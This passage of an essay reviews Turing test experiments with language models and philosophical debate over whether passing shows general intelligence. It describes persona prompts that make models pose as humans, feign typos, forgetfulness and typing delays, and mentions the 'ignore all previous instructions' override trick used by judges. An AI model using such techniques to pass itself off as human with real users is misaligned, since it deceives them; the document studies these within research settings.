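Few judges examined the players as Turing's imaginary examiner did. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12 per cent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Judges were most often right when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick for derailing language models, such as ordering them to ignore all previous instructions. These tactics were rare, and better judges may have happened to use them. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective approaches. Jones and Bergen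 attribute this to the large amount of writing about such experiences in the models' training data. Judges also tended to be right when they decided that a player was human because it didn't know something.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new Prolific participants and games fixed at fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. The median conversation had 22 messages. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent, so both language models passed again.

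Among Prolific judges, LLaMa's share fell from 65 per cent in five-minute games to 56 per cent in fifteen-minute games. With about 150 games in each condition, a fall of that size could be due to chance. In the five-minute games, though, judges did better against LLaMa when they used more of their time. Extra time may help judges a little, as the divergence calculation predicts, but ten more minutes were not enough to expose either model.

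### What the persona prompt contributes

Jones and Bergen told even the models without a persona prompt that they were about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that they were human, and gave them the rules and recent news. The persona prompt added a character, a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With this addition, GPT-4.5's share rose from 36 to 73 per cent and LLaMa's from 38 to 56.

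The drop shows that a model given only the goal did not find the manner that would achieve it, even though the same model could write like a person when given the prompt. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen similarly suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. A likely cause of the drop is the further training that chatbots receive after text prediction, which gives them the manner of a helpful assistant. Jones and Bergen did not test models that lacked this training, so their experiments can't confirm this explanation.

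The table isn't a reliable ranking of models, either. GPT-4o came last, but Jones and Bergen never gave it the persona prompt in these games. GPT-4o did have a persona prompt in an earlier experiment with one hidden player at a time, and judges took it for a human 77 per cent of the time.

A sceptic can object that the people who wrote the prompt deserve some of the credit for these passes. Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five prompts and seven models. They answer that every program needs instructions, and that further training could build the same behaviour into a model without any prompt. Their answer is good for the question of what a machine can be made to do, but weaker for what the model can work out for itself.

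They also deny that slang and other superficial tricks could explain the results. They argue that a superficial fault might make a machine lose, but that to win it has to seem more human than a real person. The judges' stated reasons weaken this argument. Linguistic style was the most common kind, given in 27 per cent of cases, and a machine can win by its style when judges decide on that basis.

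### A test that the model failed

Temtsin and colleagues got almost the opposite result at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Their judges sat in one room and the human players in another, and each judge questioned a person and GPT-4-Turbo with no time limit. In 37 games, only one judge mistook the model for the human. Temtsin and colleagues also ran Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and 16 of 37 judges correctly identified the man. The model failed by Turing's own comparison, because judges identified it more often than they identified the man, and it also fooled fewer judges than random guessing would have.

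The difference that Temtsin and colleagues stress is the lack of a time limit. Games against the model lasted about 14 minutes on average, and very few ended within five. But GPT-5 and LLaMa passed in fifteen-minute games, and Temtsin and colleagues found no relation between the length of a game and whether the verdict was right. That finding is only weak evidence that extra time doesn't help, because a judge who spots the machine quickly will also stop quickly, which could hide a real benefit.

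The model and its instructions probably mattered more. GPT-4-Turbo is older than the models that passed, and the researchers chose it over GPT-4 because it was cheaper. They told it to write formally, in no more than two sentences, with frequent grammatical errors. Few students chat like that, and Jones and Bergen had success with nearly the opposite, a character who used slang. The researchers also told the model to pause before each answer to simulate typing. A language model can't do this by itself, so unless the software added a delay, the replies would have arrived suspiciously fast.

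As a rough comparison, judges identified GPT-4o without a persona prompt in 79 per cent of five-minute games, so an older model with unsuitable instructions can do badly even when time is short. The remaining gap to 97 per cent could come from the longer games or from the setting. Everyone at Canterbury belonged to one university, and people with a shared background can test each other on more things. Jones and Bergen suggest this is one reason their students were harder to fool than the Prolific participants. No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time with the same model, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

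### The Finnish test and the questions that helped

Both of those experiments were in English. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which has much less training text and an everyday spoken form that differs markedly from the written standard. They preregistered that prediction and tested GPT-5.2 with 36 participants in May 2026. Each participant judged one game and was the human player in another. The judge sent a question to both hidden players, saw their answers together, and gave a provisional verdict before asking the next question. Games had no time limit and took 30 to 100 minutes.

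The prediction was wrong. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were incorrect, and 3 didn't count because the judge was too unsure. This meets the usual standard for a pass, though the sample is too small to establish that judges were guessing. Without the undecided cases, the result is compatible with a true success rate for judges of anywhere from about 35 to 67 per cent.

Segersven and Henttonen had GPT-5.2 write its own persona prompt. They described the experiment to the model, and it produced instructions to be a Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes briefly, hesitates, forgets details and avoids sounding helpful or well organised. GPT-5.2 could therefore work out what it takes to appear human, at least when asked to do so as a separate step. Their one addition was to have the software tell the model to make each answer about as long as the human player's, which made the game easier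 for the model by removing a clue that judges might have used.

Segersven and Henttonen also classified what the judge relied on in each of the 178 provisional verdicts. The score in the table is the number of correct verdicts minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total number of verdicts, including undecided ones. It would be 1 if judges were always right and 0 if they did no better than chance.

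| What the judge relied on | Verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Known habits and limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories, feelings and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Physical surroundings and sensory experience | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typos | 58 | −0.35 |

Knowledge of how language models behave helped judges most, although with only 24 verdicts the benefit falls just short of statistical significance. Judges who looked for evidence of a body in a physical place did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that a machine without senses would give itself away in conversation, since it rests on only 14 verdicts. In an earlier test, Segersven found that a model fluent in rock climbers' slang could not talk convincingly about fear.

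Judges were usually wrong when they relied on language. In 23 cases they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign that a person had written the answer, and they were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. One judge, for example, asked what advice the players would give to their ten-year-old selves. One answer recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The other offered vaguer advice about not worrying what people think, and the judge chose it as human because it had a missing comma and a casual verb form. Segersven notes that language had been the most reliable clue in older games, where people imitated members of a group they did not belong to.

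### Text without signs, or judges who miss them

A machine can pass because its text has no signs of its source, as with a perfect predictor, or because the judges miss the signs that are there. The verdict is the same in both cases, so a pass alone doesn't establish that the machine has matched human text.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, measured the text and the judges separately. They used short stories about deception, irony or misunderstanding, each followed by an open question about what a character meant or thought. They paired 120 answers from people with 120 from GPT-5, keeping only correct answers so that mistakes about the story would not reveal who wrote an answer. A simple classifier using twelve features, including length, typos and punctuation, identified the human answer in 92.5 per cent of pairs. For a similar set of answers from the older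 GPT-4, the figure was 98.3 per cent, so the newer model's answers were closer to people's but still far from identical.

Zhao and colleagues then showed the GPT-5 pairs to 1,920 people, who each judged one pair. On a standard measure of discrimination, where 0 means guessing, people scored 0.77 when asked to find the machine's answer and 0.27 when asked to find the person's. GPT-5 scored 2.09 and 2.01 when it judged the same pairs, so the text contained much information that people didn't use. People still tended to treat length as a clue, which had worked for GPT-4 but didn't work for GPT-5. GPT-5's answers stood out for dense punctuation and a lack of typos, but most people made little use of either. Frequent chatbot users did better, but only when asked to find the machine's answer.

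Other studies of short written pieces support the same conclusion. In *A moral Turing test*, people who read justifications for moral and other choices identified the source more often than chance but less than 75 per cent of the time. Software can do far better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detection programs on a large collection of texts. The best, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. It remained largely accurate on passages of under 50 words and on text that other software had altered to seem more human.

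Zhao and colleagues used single answers to short stories, not live conversation, and they had not told GPT-5 to imitate a person. A persona prompt that calls for slang and careless typing would remove the clues their classifier relied on. Language models are also not always good judges. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. A judge that calls nearly everyone human would get a result like that even if it could tell answers apart when forced to choose, as the judge in Zhao and colleagues' study was.

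In the live games, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. They would have picked it about half the time if its messages had been indistinguishable from people's, so something in the text differed and the judges misread it. Reversing every verdict would have made them right in nearly three games out of four. The Finnish judges made a similar mistake when they trusted colloquial language. At least part of these models' success therefore came from judges' mistaken ideas about machines, which people can correct with practice.

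### Harder versions of the test

Wellyanto and colleagues tested judges who knew the human player. They built a system to imitate a member of their team, using ten years of that person's private messages, and had 20 friends and colleagues judge conversations of up to ten minutes. Judges chose correctly in 13 of 20 rounds when the system played against the real person, and preferred the system in 7 of 10 when it played against a friend imitating that person. Neither result differs significantly from chance, and with so few rounds the judges' true success rate at telling the system from the real person could be anywhere from about 43 to 82 per cent. The rules also made impersonation easier, because players had to discuss a set problem, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and could not ask what someone had given them for their birthday.

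*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) ran the test with more players. It put 17 people and 19 language models into group discussions where everyone was both judge and player, and people still sometimes mistook models for humans.

The most demanding version of the test with agreed rules comes from a bet. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who thinks human conversation depends on having a body, bet that none would. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that $20,000 is at stake and that Kurzweil did not accept that Eugene Goostman had passed.

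Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours apiece. Each judge therefore does eight hours of interviews, for a total of 24 hours per trial. The judges must not know the human players, and every player may invent a life story. The judges are picked by a committee of one member from each side of the bet and a neutral third, which could choose experts.

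The computer must meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must call it human. Each judge also ranks the four players from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. The second condition is strict, because even a perfect imitator would be as likely to rank low as any of the three people and so would meet it only somewhat more than half the time, counting ties.

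No test with two-hour interviews appears to have taken place by December 2026. Jones and Bergen leave games of an hour or more to future research, along with expert judges, rewards for correct verdicts, and practice with feedback. The Finnish games lasted nearly that long, but judges asked a median of only five questions. At the pace of the fifteen-minute games, a two-hour interview would contain about 175 messages, eight times as many as any model has had to handle in Jones and Bergen's experiments.

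Forecasters expect a machine to pass the test. In October 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning his bet, on Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. The central estimate on another Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), was May 2029. Both forecasts predate the publication of the fifteen-minute and Finnish results.

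## Whether a pass shows general intelligence

At least three language models, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and LLaMa, have passed the Turing test in conversations of five or fifteen minutes, but few people conclude from this alone that they have general intelligence. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether even a perfect performance would be enough. In February 2026, four researchers revived the dispute by arguing in *Nature* that AGI already exists.

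### The test that only seagulls pass

A pass is sufficient for general intelligence if every machine that passes has it, and necessary if every machine that has it would pass. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) illustrates the difference with a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight. They reject moving through the air, because a thrown pebble does that, staying aloft, because clouds do that, and having wings and feathers, because penguins have both but can't fly. They devise a test instead. They watch two radar screens, one tracking a real seagull and the other a machine, and the machine passes if they can never tell which is which.

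Anything that passes the seagull test can certainly fly, but helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds would all fail it. The philosophers accept this because they conclude nothing from a failure. French objects that they are testing only for flight like a Nordic seagull's, which is little help in understanding flight. He thinks the Turing test has the same fault. A very intelligent machine that answered in an inhuman way would fail, and the test can't measure degrees of intelligence, such as the difference between a sparrow's and a dog's.

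French accepted that a pass would prove intelligence, but he had a very demanding test in mind. He expected that only a machine that had experienced the world as people do could pass the Turing test. His islanders may run any experiment they like for as long as they like. If they had only five minutes and didn't know much about birds, a well-flown kite might pass.

### Block's lookup machine

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that even a perfect pass would not be sufficient for intelligence. He imagined all the conversations that two people could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because the number of words is finite and people type at limited speed. A huge team of programmers goes through them and keeps those in which the second speaker always says something sensible. The machine stores these conversations. When the judge types sentence A,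 the machine picks at random a stored conversation that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, it picks one that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence. A version that needs less storage uses a branching tree, with a single reply to each thing the judge might type at each point.

This machine could respond sensibly to anything the judge typed in that hour, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, which produces brilliant games but no evidence that the copier is brilliant.

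Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but had very different inner workings, so a machine need not think as people do. He judged the lookup machine unintelligent because its processing isn't rich enough, although he admitted he could not say exactly what this richness consists of.

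This objection also applies to a test that requires a body. A robot whose cameras and other sensors have limited resolution can receive only finitely many sequences of input in a given time, so programmers could in principle store a suitable movement for each one. If the lookup machine shows that passing the typed test does not imply general intelligence, a similar robot shows the same about Harnad's Total Turing Test.

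McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether the machine is really unintelligent. Suppose researchers had a program that modelled a human mind, and other software converted it into a table of everything it would say in an hour. McDermott regards the table as an optimised version of the original program, with the same intelligence and a shorter lifespan. Nobody thought up its replies in advance, so they can't be credited to anyone else. One could still object that the thinking took place while the software was building the table. But the example makes it harder to dismiss every lookup table as obviously mindless.

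### Why nobody could build it

Suppose that a conversation is 300 words long and that each word carries 10 bits of information, as if the speaker were choosing among about 1,000 equally likely words each time. The number of possible conversations is then

2^(300 × 10) = 2³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁰³

The observable universe contains some 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole conversation, the table would fill 10⁸²³ universes.

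Ten bits per word is a high estimate. At 1 bit per character, or about 5 bits per word, the number falls to about 10⁴⁵¹. The tree version is smaller still, because it needs branches only for what the judge might type. If the judge types half the words, the tree needs about 10²²⁶ branches, which is still far too many to be practical.

Block knew this, and his own estimate for an hour's conversation was 10¹⁵⁰⁰. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was disputing a claim about what intelligence is, and a single imaginary exception is enough to refute such a claim. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) concedes the logical point but argues that a pass can still be overwhelming evidence that a machine in our universe is not using a lookup table.

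His argument starts with a random sample of conversations. If someone throws 100 darts at random at a board and 75 land in a red area, the red area very probably covers more than half the board. Similarly, suppose a machine responds sensibly in at least 75 per cent of k randomly chosen conversations. If it could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability of this result would be less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A lookup machine that did this well would therefore need stored replies for a large share of all possible conversations, including those that no judge ever tried.

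Shieber then estimates how much any machine could store. He calculates the capacity of the universe from the smallest region of space that could hold one bit, and rounds it up to 10²⁰⁰ bits. A table of that size could cover conversations of up to log₂ 10²⁰⁰ bits, which is roughly 670 bits or 140 words. People speak that many words in less than a minute. If the true capacity were 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would rise only to about 800 words. But typing is slower than speech, and a five-minute game of eight short messages may contain fewer than 140 words.

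An actual program's size sets a much tighter limit. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable values, which take up about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each. Even if each stored reply needed only one bit, a table of that size could cover the judge's likely messages only up to about 43 bits, or eight or nine words. LLaMa was still answering sensibly late in fifteen-minute games, so it must have worked out most of its replies.

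### Shallow methods and weak judges

Shieber says that he has answered only Block's argument and has not proved that a pass is sufficient. A program can be far too small to store every conversation and still lack general intelligence. Block himself suggested a hybrid, with a modest number of stored conversations and a "bag of tricks" like that of ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot. ELIZA looked for keywords, so if someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it would ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. If it found no keyword, it might return to an earlier remark. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, and his secretary once asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block also pointed out that real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a program doesn't need to be perfect to match them.

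The history of public contests supports his suspicion. According to Gonçalves, a program called PC Therapist won the first three editions of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest that began in the early 1990s. Its author was a psychology graduate turned programmer. In 1995, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged Hugh Loebner to revoke his "stupid prize".

Language models are much harder to dismiss than these programs, because nobody wrote their replies or their rules of conversation. They are more like another of Block's imaginary machines, which works out what you would type by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. It needs no table of conversations, so Shieber's limit on storage doesn't apply. Block thought this machine wouldn't be intelligent either, since it would only be calculating what you would do. But Shieber reports that Block later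 said it went too far to make a similar claim about a robot that follows a description of someone's psychology. A language model also calculates what a person would probably write, but from patterns in text. Intuitions about whether such a machine thinks are much less reliable than intuitions about a lookup table.

### How much a pass should raise confidence

If a pass is evidence and not proof, its strength depends on how often machines without general intelligence would also pass. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

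new odds = old odds × P(pass, if generally intelligent) / P(pass, if not)

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a generally intelligent machine with suitable instructions has an 80 per cent chance of passing a five-minute test with ordinary judges. A good conversational program without general intelligence has a 40 per cent chance, because judges mostly make small talk and often misread style. A pass then doubles the odds that the machine is generally intelligent. Someone who thought the chance was 20 per cent before the test (odds of 1 to 4) would now think it was 33 per cent (odds of 1 to 2).

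Suppose the machine then takes a long test with expert judges who have practised on language models. A generally intelligent machine might have only a 60 per cent chance of passing, because experts could recognise it by some inhuman habit. A machine without general intelligence might have a 2 per cent chance, even after passing the short test. A pass would therefore multiply the odds that the machine is generally intelligent by 30, to 15 to 1.

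| Initial confidence | After a five-minute pass | After a long expert test too |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 38% |
| 20% | 33% | 94% |
| 50% | 67% | 98% |

If the machine failed the long test, confidence that it has general intelligence would fall only from 33 to 17 per cent, because many intelligent machines would also fail, just as helicopters fail the seagull test even though they can fly. A thousand more five-minute games wouldn't help much. They would make it nearly certain that the machine can pass five-minute games, but the main doubt is whether a machine without general intelligence can pass them too.

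The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, gives a reason to judge machines and people differently. Shoppers can usually tell at a glance that fruit in a grocery is real, but a glance would not be enough if they knew that many people had spent years making imitations. Similarly, good conversation is weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine that engineers trained on human writing than in a person. In the formula, both that training and a persona prompt raise the chance that a machine without general intelligence would pass. Maudlin's argument applies much less to evidence that imitation could not produce, such as a correct solution to a previously unsolved problem.

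### Humanlikeness and intelligence

Benjamin Bergen, who ran the tests with Jones, now thinks the Turing test "increasingly" measures humanlikeness. In UC San Diego's announcement, he says that AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, so "the real issue isn't raw brainpower". A machine that answered every question as well as it could would reveal that it wasn't human, so GPT-5.2's persona prompt for the Finnish test called for some forgetfulness.

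The persona prompt is the best evidence for Bergen's view. It roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate in five-minute games. The model presumably had the same underlying abilities with and without the prompt, so the increase is hard to explain as a difference in intelligence.

Seeming human does take some intelligence, though. ELIZA could not have followed a persona prompt, and playing a character for fifteen minutes of unpredictable questions takes memory, common sense and some idea of what other people expect. But once a machine can keep up the conversation, further competence doesn't help it pass and may have to be hidden. The test can therefore distinguish a weak machine from a moderately capable one, but is a poor way to compare two strong ones.

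Gonçalves defends Turing against the charge that his test rewards trickery, and blames Weizenbaum for the test's reputation. Weizenbaum wrote an article in 1962 about how to make a computer *appear* intelligent, and later applied the idea in ELIZA, which gave scripted replies. Turing asked whether a machine could learn to converse well enough to be mistaken for a person. He expected it to pick up human fallibility while learning, without "special coaching". Language models meet this standard better than ELIZA did, because they learnt language from examples. But the persona prompt that enabled GPT-4.5 to pass looks very much like special coaching.

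Gonçalves also argues that researchers have learned from the passes that a machine can master language from patterns of use, without handwritten rules, and that its abilities improve markedly once the training data and computing power exceed certain thresholds. He asks who would have said beforehand that learning and using language required no intelligence. People who say so now may be showing what he calls the AI effect, the habit of deciding, once a machine can do a task, that the task never needed intelligence.

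People are sometimes justified in deciding, after a machine masters a task, that the task does not require general intelligence. Chess programs showed that a machine can play superb chess and do nothing else, which few people could have been sure of beforehand. Conversation covers far more subjects than chess, so concluding that language models lack general intelligence requires evidence that they fail at other things.

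### The argument that AGI already exists

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a Comment, or short opinion piece, in *Nature*, argues that it does. Four researchers wrote it: the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing tests) and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and they assume that people have it.

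Chen and colleagues' main principle is to ask no more of a machine than of a person. We infer that other people understand from how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and no single test is decisive. Chen and colleagues therefore reject requirements that individual people don't meet, such as knowing everything or never making mistakes. They also deny that a machine must work like a brain or set its own goals. Their example is the Oracle of Delphi, which would be intelligent if it answered accurately, even if it spoke only when asked a question.

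Erika Johnson, who summarised the Comment for the university, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest, the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. Chen and colleagues judged that the best language models had reached the first two levels, and that this was enough to show general intelligence, since most people are credited with it on much weaker evidence.

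A pass therefore plays only a small part in their case. In the Bayesian example, they would multiply the odds by a separate ratio for each kind of task, and many moderate ratios together can support a strong conclusion. But this works only if the tests are reasonably independent. If models did well on all of them for the same misleading reason, such as having been trained on very similar questions, the evidence would be much weaker than it looked.

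### Replies to the Comment

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that developers increasingly train models on test questions or close imitations of them, so a model with a high score may still do poorly in unfamiliar situations. They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In one experiment they cite, models and people judged how reliable news sources were. Their verdicts often agreed, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models still gave confident verdicts.

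Overconfidence of that kind is a weakness in any job that involves deciding what to believe. The difference in process is a weaker objection, as Block's Martians show. It counts against general intelligence only if it makes models fail where people succeed.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects to treating people and language models as two comparable black boxes. Vannacci argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do, whereas we can explain what a language model does because engineers built it to predict tokens. Vannacci would accept that a machine had general intelligence only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

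That standard seems impossible to meet. Any machine that works has a mechanism that explains its behaviour, and discovering it should not make the machine less intelligent. If neuroscientists explained the brain completely, people would not stop being intelligent. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also doesn't explain how it solves a particular problem, much as knowing that evolution selected brains for survival doesn't explain how someone proves a theorem. Leon Bergen says of language models that "we do not understand why we were successful". Maudlin goes further than Vannacci and takes language models as proof that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

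AI systems' work in mathematics is now stronger evidence of intellectual depth than any conversation could be. Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed early AI successes on the Erdős problems, a large collection of open questions, partly because some had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were hard. Obscurity can't explain why the major problems that AI systems solved later in 2026 had stayed open. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that AI proofs mostly recombine existing techniques, but many human proofs do too.

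Proofs are much weaker evidence of breadth. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a formal proof, so a system can make thousands of attempts and discard the ones that fail. There is no similar check for whether a machine has comforted a grieving friend or judged a business partner correctly. A machine that could only prove difficult theorems would be as specialised as Gunderson's vacuum cleaner.

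The essay *Turing cycles* (2026) argues that the question in the Comment's title is badly posed because human-level intelligence consists of several related abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. It also objects that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that people often use for superintelligence and that brings to mind film robots such as C-3PO. The philosopher Daniel Story finds a similar shift in their definition. They first say that general intelligence requires the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do, but when critics mention control of the body, they say that it isn't needed.

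Chen and colleagues can reply that human abilities are a mixture too, and that we still call people generally intelligent. But in people the abilities tend to occur together, which is why an employer can learn a good deal about a candidate from a short interview. Someone who can discuss a subject intelligently for an hour can usually also learn a new task, notice when an instruction makes no sense and remember the next day what a colleague said. A machine can have some of these abilities without the others. A language model may write a better legal argument than most lawyers and still lose a client's instructions as soon as the conversation ends, unless its developers have given it some way to store them.

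## Whether text can carry knowledge of the senses and the body

Before language models, people often expected machines to fail the Turing test because the judge could ask about things people learn by having a body. Programs have since passed short games, which counts against this expectation. But few judges in those games had prepared their questions, and a judge who knew what to ask might do better. Whether such questions exist depends on how much information about seeing, smelling and moving people's writing contains, and on how much of it a program can extract.

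### Kapor's argument and Kurzweil's reply

Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, and gave his reasons in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002). Kurzweil expected a computer to get its knowledge from scanned books and other printed matter. Kapor answered that people learn mainly from experience and that book learning is only "a layer on top of that". He argued that people can't fully put into words most of what they know about physical, perceptual and emotional life. Since this knowledge isn't written down, a computer can't get it from a library, and a clever judge will notice what the computer doesn't know.

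Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, agreed that most experience is not book learning. He expected future machines to have bodies, in real or virtual reality, and to learn by dealing with people and watching them interact. He admitted that a machine's history would still differ from a person's. He thought a machine would have to exceed human intelligence to pass as human, because it would have to defend a made-up past, which even people find harder than defending a real one.

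Both men therefore assumed that reading alone would not be enough. But LLaMa-3.1-405B, which learnt from text and has no body of either kind, kept up an invented identity well enough to pass in fifteen-minute games. A two-hour interview under the rules of the bet would be a much harder test of that identity.

Kapor's argument is weak where it assumes that if people can't state this knowledge, their writing doesn't contain it. Someone who couldn't explain what makes a smell pleasant may still write that a bakery smelled wonderful and a changing room smelled bad. Over millions of pages, remarks like these could reveal a great deal that no single writer could put into words.

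### French's subcognitive questions

In the 1990 paper that contains the seagull test, Robert French had already designed questions that depend on this kind of knowledge. He called a question "subcognitive" if it reveals the unconscious associations between ideas that people build up over a lifetime. One example is "Rate dry leaves as hiding places". No definition of dry leaves mentions hiding, but people who played in piles of them as children make the connection at once. Another question is how plausible "Flugly" is as a child's name for a teddy bear. Although it would be a hopeless surname for a glamorous film star, French thought it quite plausible for a teddy bear, because the sound calls up "snugly" and "cuddly", and even "ugly" suggests the Ugly Duckling.

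Before the test, the judge asks 50 to 100 such questions of people from the same culture as the human player and averages their ratings. During the test, she asks both players the same questions and decides that the one whose ratings are closer to the averages is the human.

The number of questions she needs depends on how far the machine's ratings are from people's. Suppose that individuals' ratings vary around the average with a standard deviation of s points, and that the machine's vary just as much but around a value b points away. If the judge adds up each player's squared distances from the averages, she will be right 95 per cent of the time after roughly this many questions:

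n = 10.8 × s²(s² + b²) / b⁴

Suppose, for illustration, that s is 2 points on a ten-point scale. She then needs about 22 questions to detect an error of 2 points and about 220 to detect an error of 1 point. Even with 100 questions, she would misjudge a machine with the smaller error more than one time in eight. A five-minute game of eight messages is far too short to detect either error reliably.

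French's rule has a loophole like the one for a judge who looks only for surprising answers. A machine that always gave the average rating would be closer to the averages than almost any real person, so the judge would also have to check whether a player's ratings were too typical.

French argued that Turing's supporters could not simply ban such questions as unfair, because ordinary questions about jokes, advertising slogans or lines of poetry depend on the same associations. So does the question about a summer's day in Turing's own paper. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he argued that typed questions can also reveal physical differences. When he asked people whether a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels more like cold water on the head, a slap, cold soup in the mouth, or a foot waking up after being asleep, everyone chose the foot.

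Another of his questions has the players press their palms together with the fingertips touching, fold down the two middle fingers until the knuckles meet, and then try to move the other pairs of fingers apart. The ring fingers won't separate. A person discovers this by trying it, but a machine without hands would need a detailed theory of the muscles, unless it had read the answer somewhere.

French accepted that many intelligent people would fail a test like this, including people with disabilities or from other cultures. He imagined someone with eyes on his knees, whose answers about long trousers and falling off bicycles would reveal the difference. He therefore thought the Turing test too narrow to measure intelligence in general.

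### Turney's search engine

The AI researcher Peter Turney agreed that the test was too narrow, but not that a machine needs a body to answer French's questions. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, tried to answer them with AltaVista, a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages. His method measures how strongly two words or phrases are associated by how often they occur together:

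score(A, B) = log₂ [ P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)) ]

If A and B appear together as often as expected by chance, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0. If they appear together twice that often, the score is 1 bit. Comparing several candidates for B with the same A requires only the share of pages containing B that have A nearby. For some questions, Turney defined "nearby" as within ten words.

To rate three things as musical instruments, he counted the pages that contained each phrase and how many of those pages had "musical instruments" near it. He rated the thing with the lowest share 1 and the one with the highest share 10, and placed the third in between.

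| Phrase | Pages | Pages with "musical instruments" nearby | Share | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana peels | 2,998 | 1 | 0.00033 | 1 |
| Radios | 1,006,207 | 1,253 | 0.0012 | 4 |
| Coconut shells | 1,880 | 5 | 0.0027 | 10 |

The order is sensible, and people in an informal survey agreed with it. But the result for coconut shells is based on only five pages, and the result for banana peels on one. When Turney asked about smells, he found no relevant pages for a wet bath towel or a hospital corridor, so both got a default rating of 5. For "Flugly", he searched for capitalised words beginning with "Flu". The only page that connected one with a glamorous actress was about an advertising campaign by the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board. His ratings for "Flugly" still came out in the order French expected, with the teddy bear first and the actress last, but this looks like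 luck.

Turney also turned each question into a search query himself. To avoid adjusting the queries until the answers looked right, he allowed himself only one attempt per question and fixed the rating scale in advance. He claimed to have shown only that a machine without a body could give humanlike answers to such questions. He thought human writing contained a lot of this hidden knowledge.

### The rejoinder, and French's later view

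In *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, French and Labiouse (2001) tried Turney's method on new questions. They had 26 students rate lawyers as sharks, telephones, kangaroos, "slimeballs" and other things. The students gave their highest ratings to slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks. Turney's method put slimeballs at the bottom with a rating of 1.06, slightly below kangaroos at 1.17.

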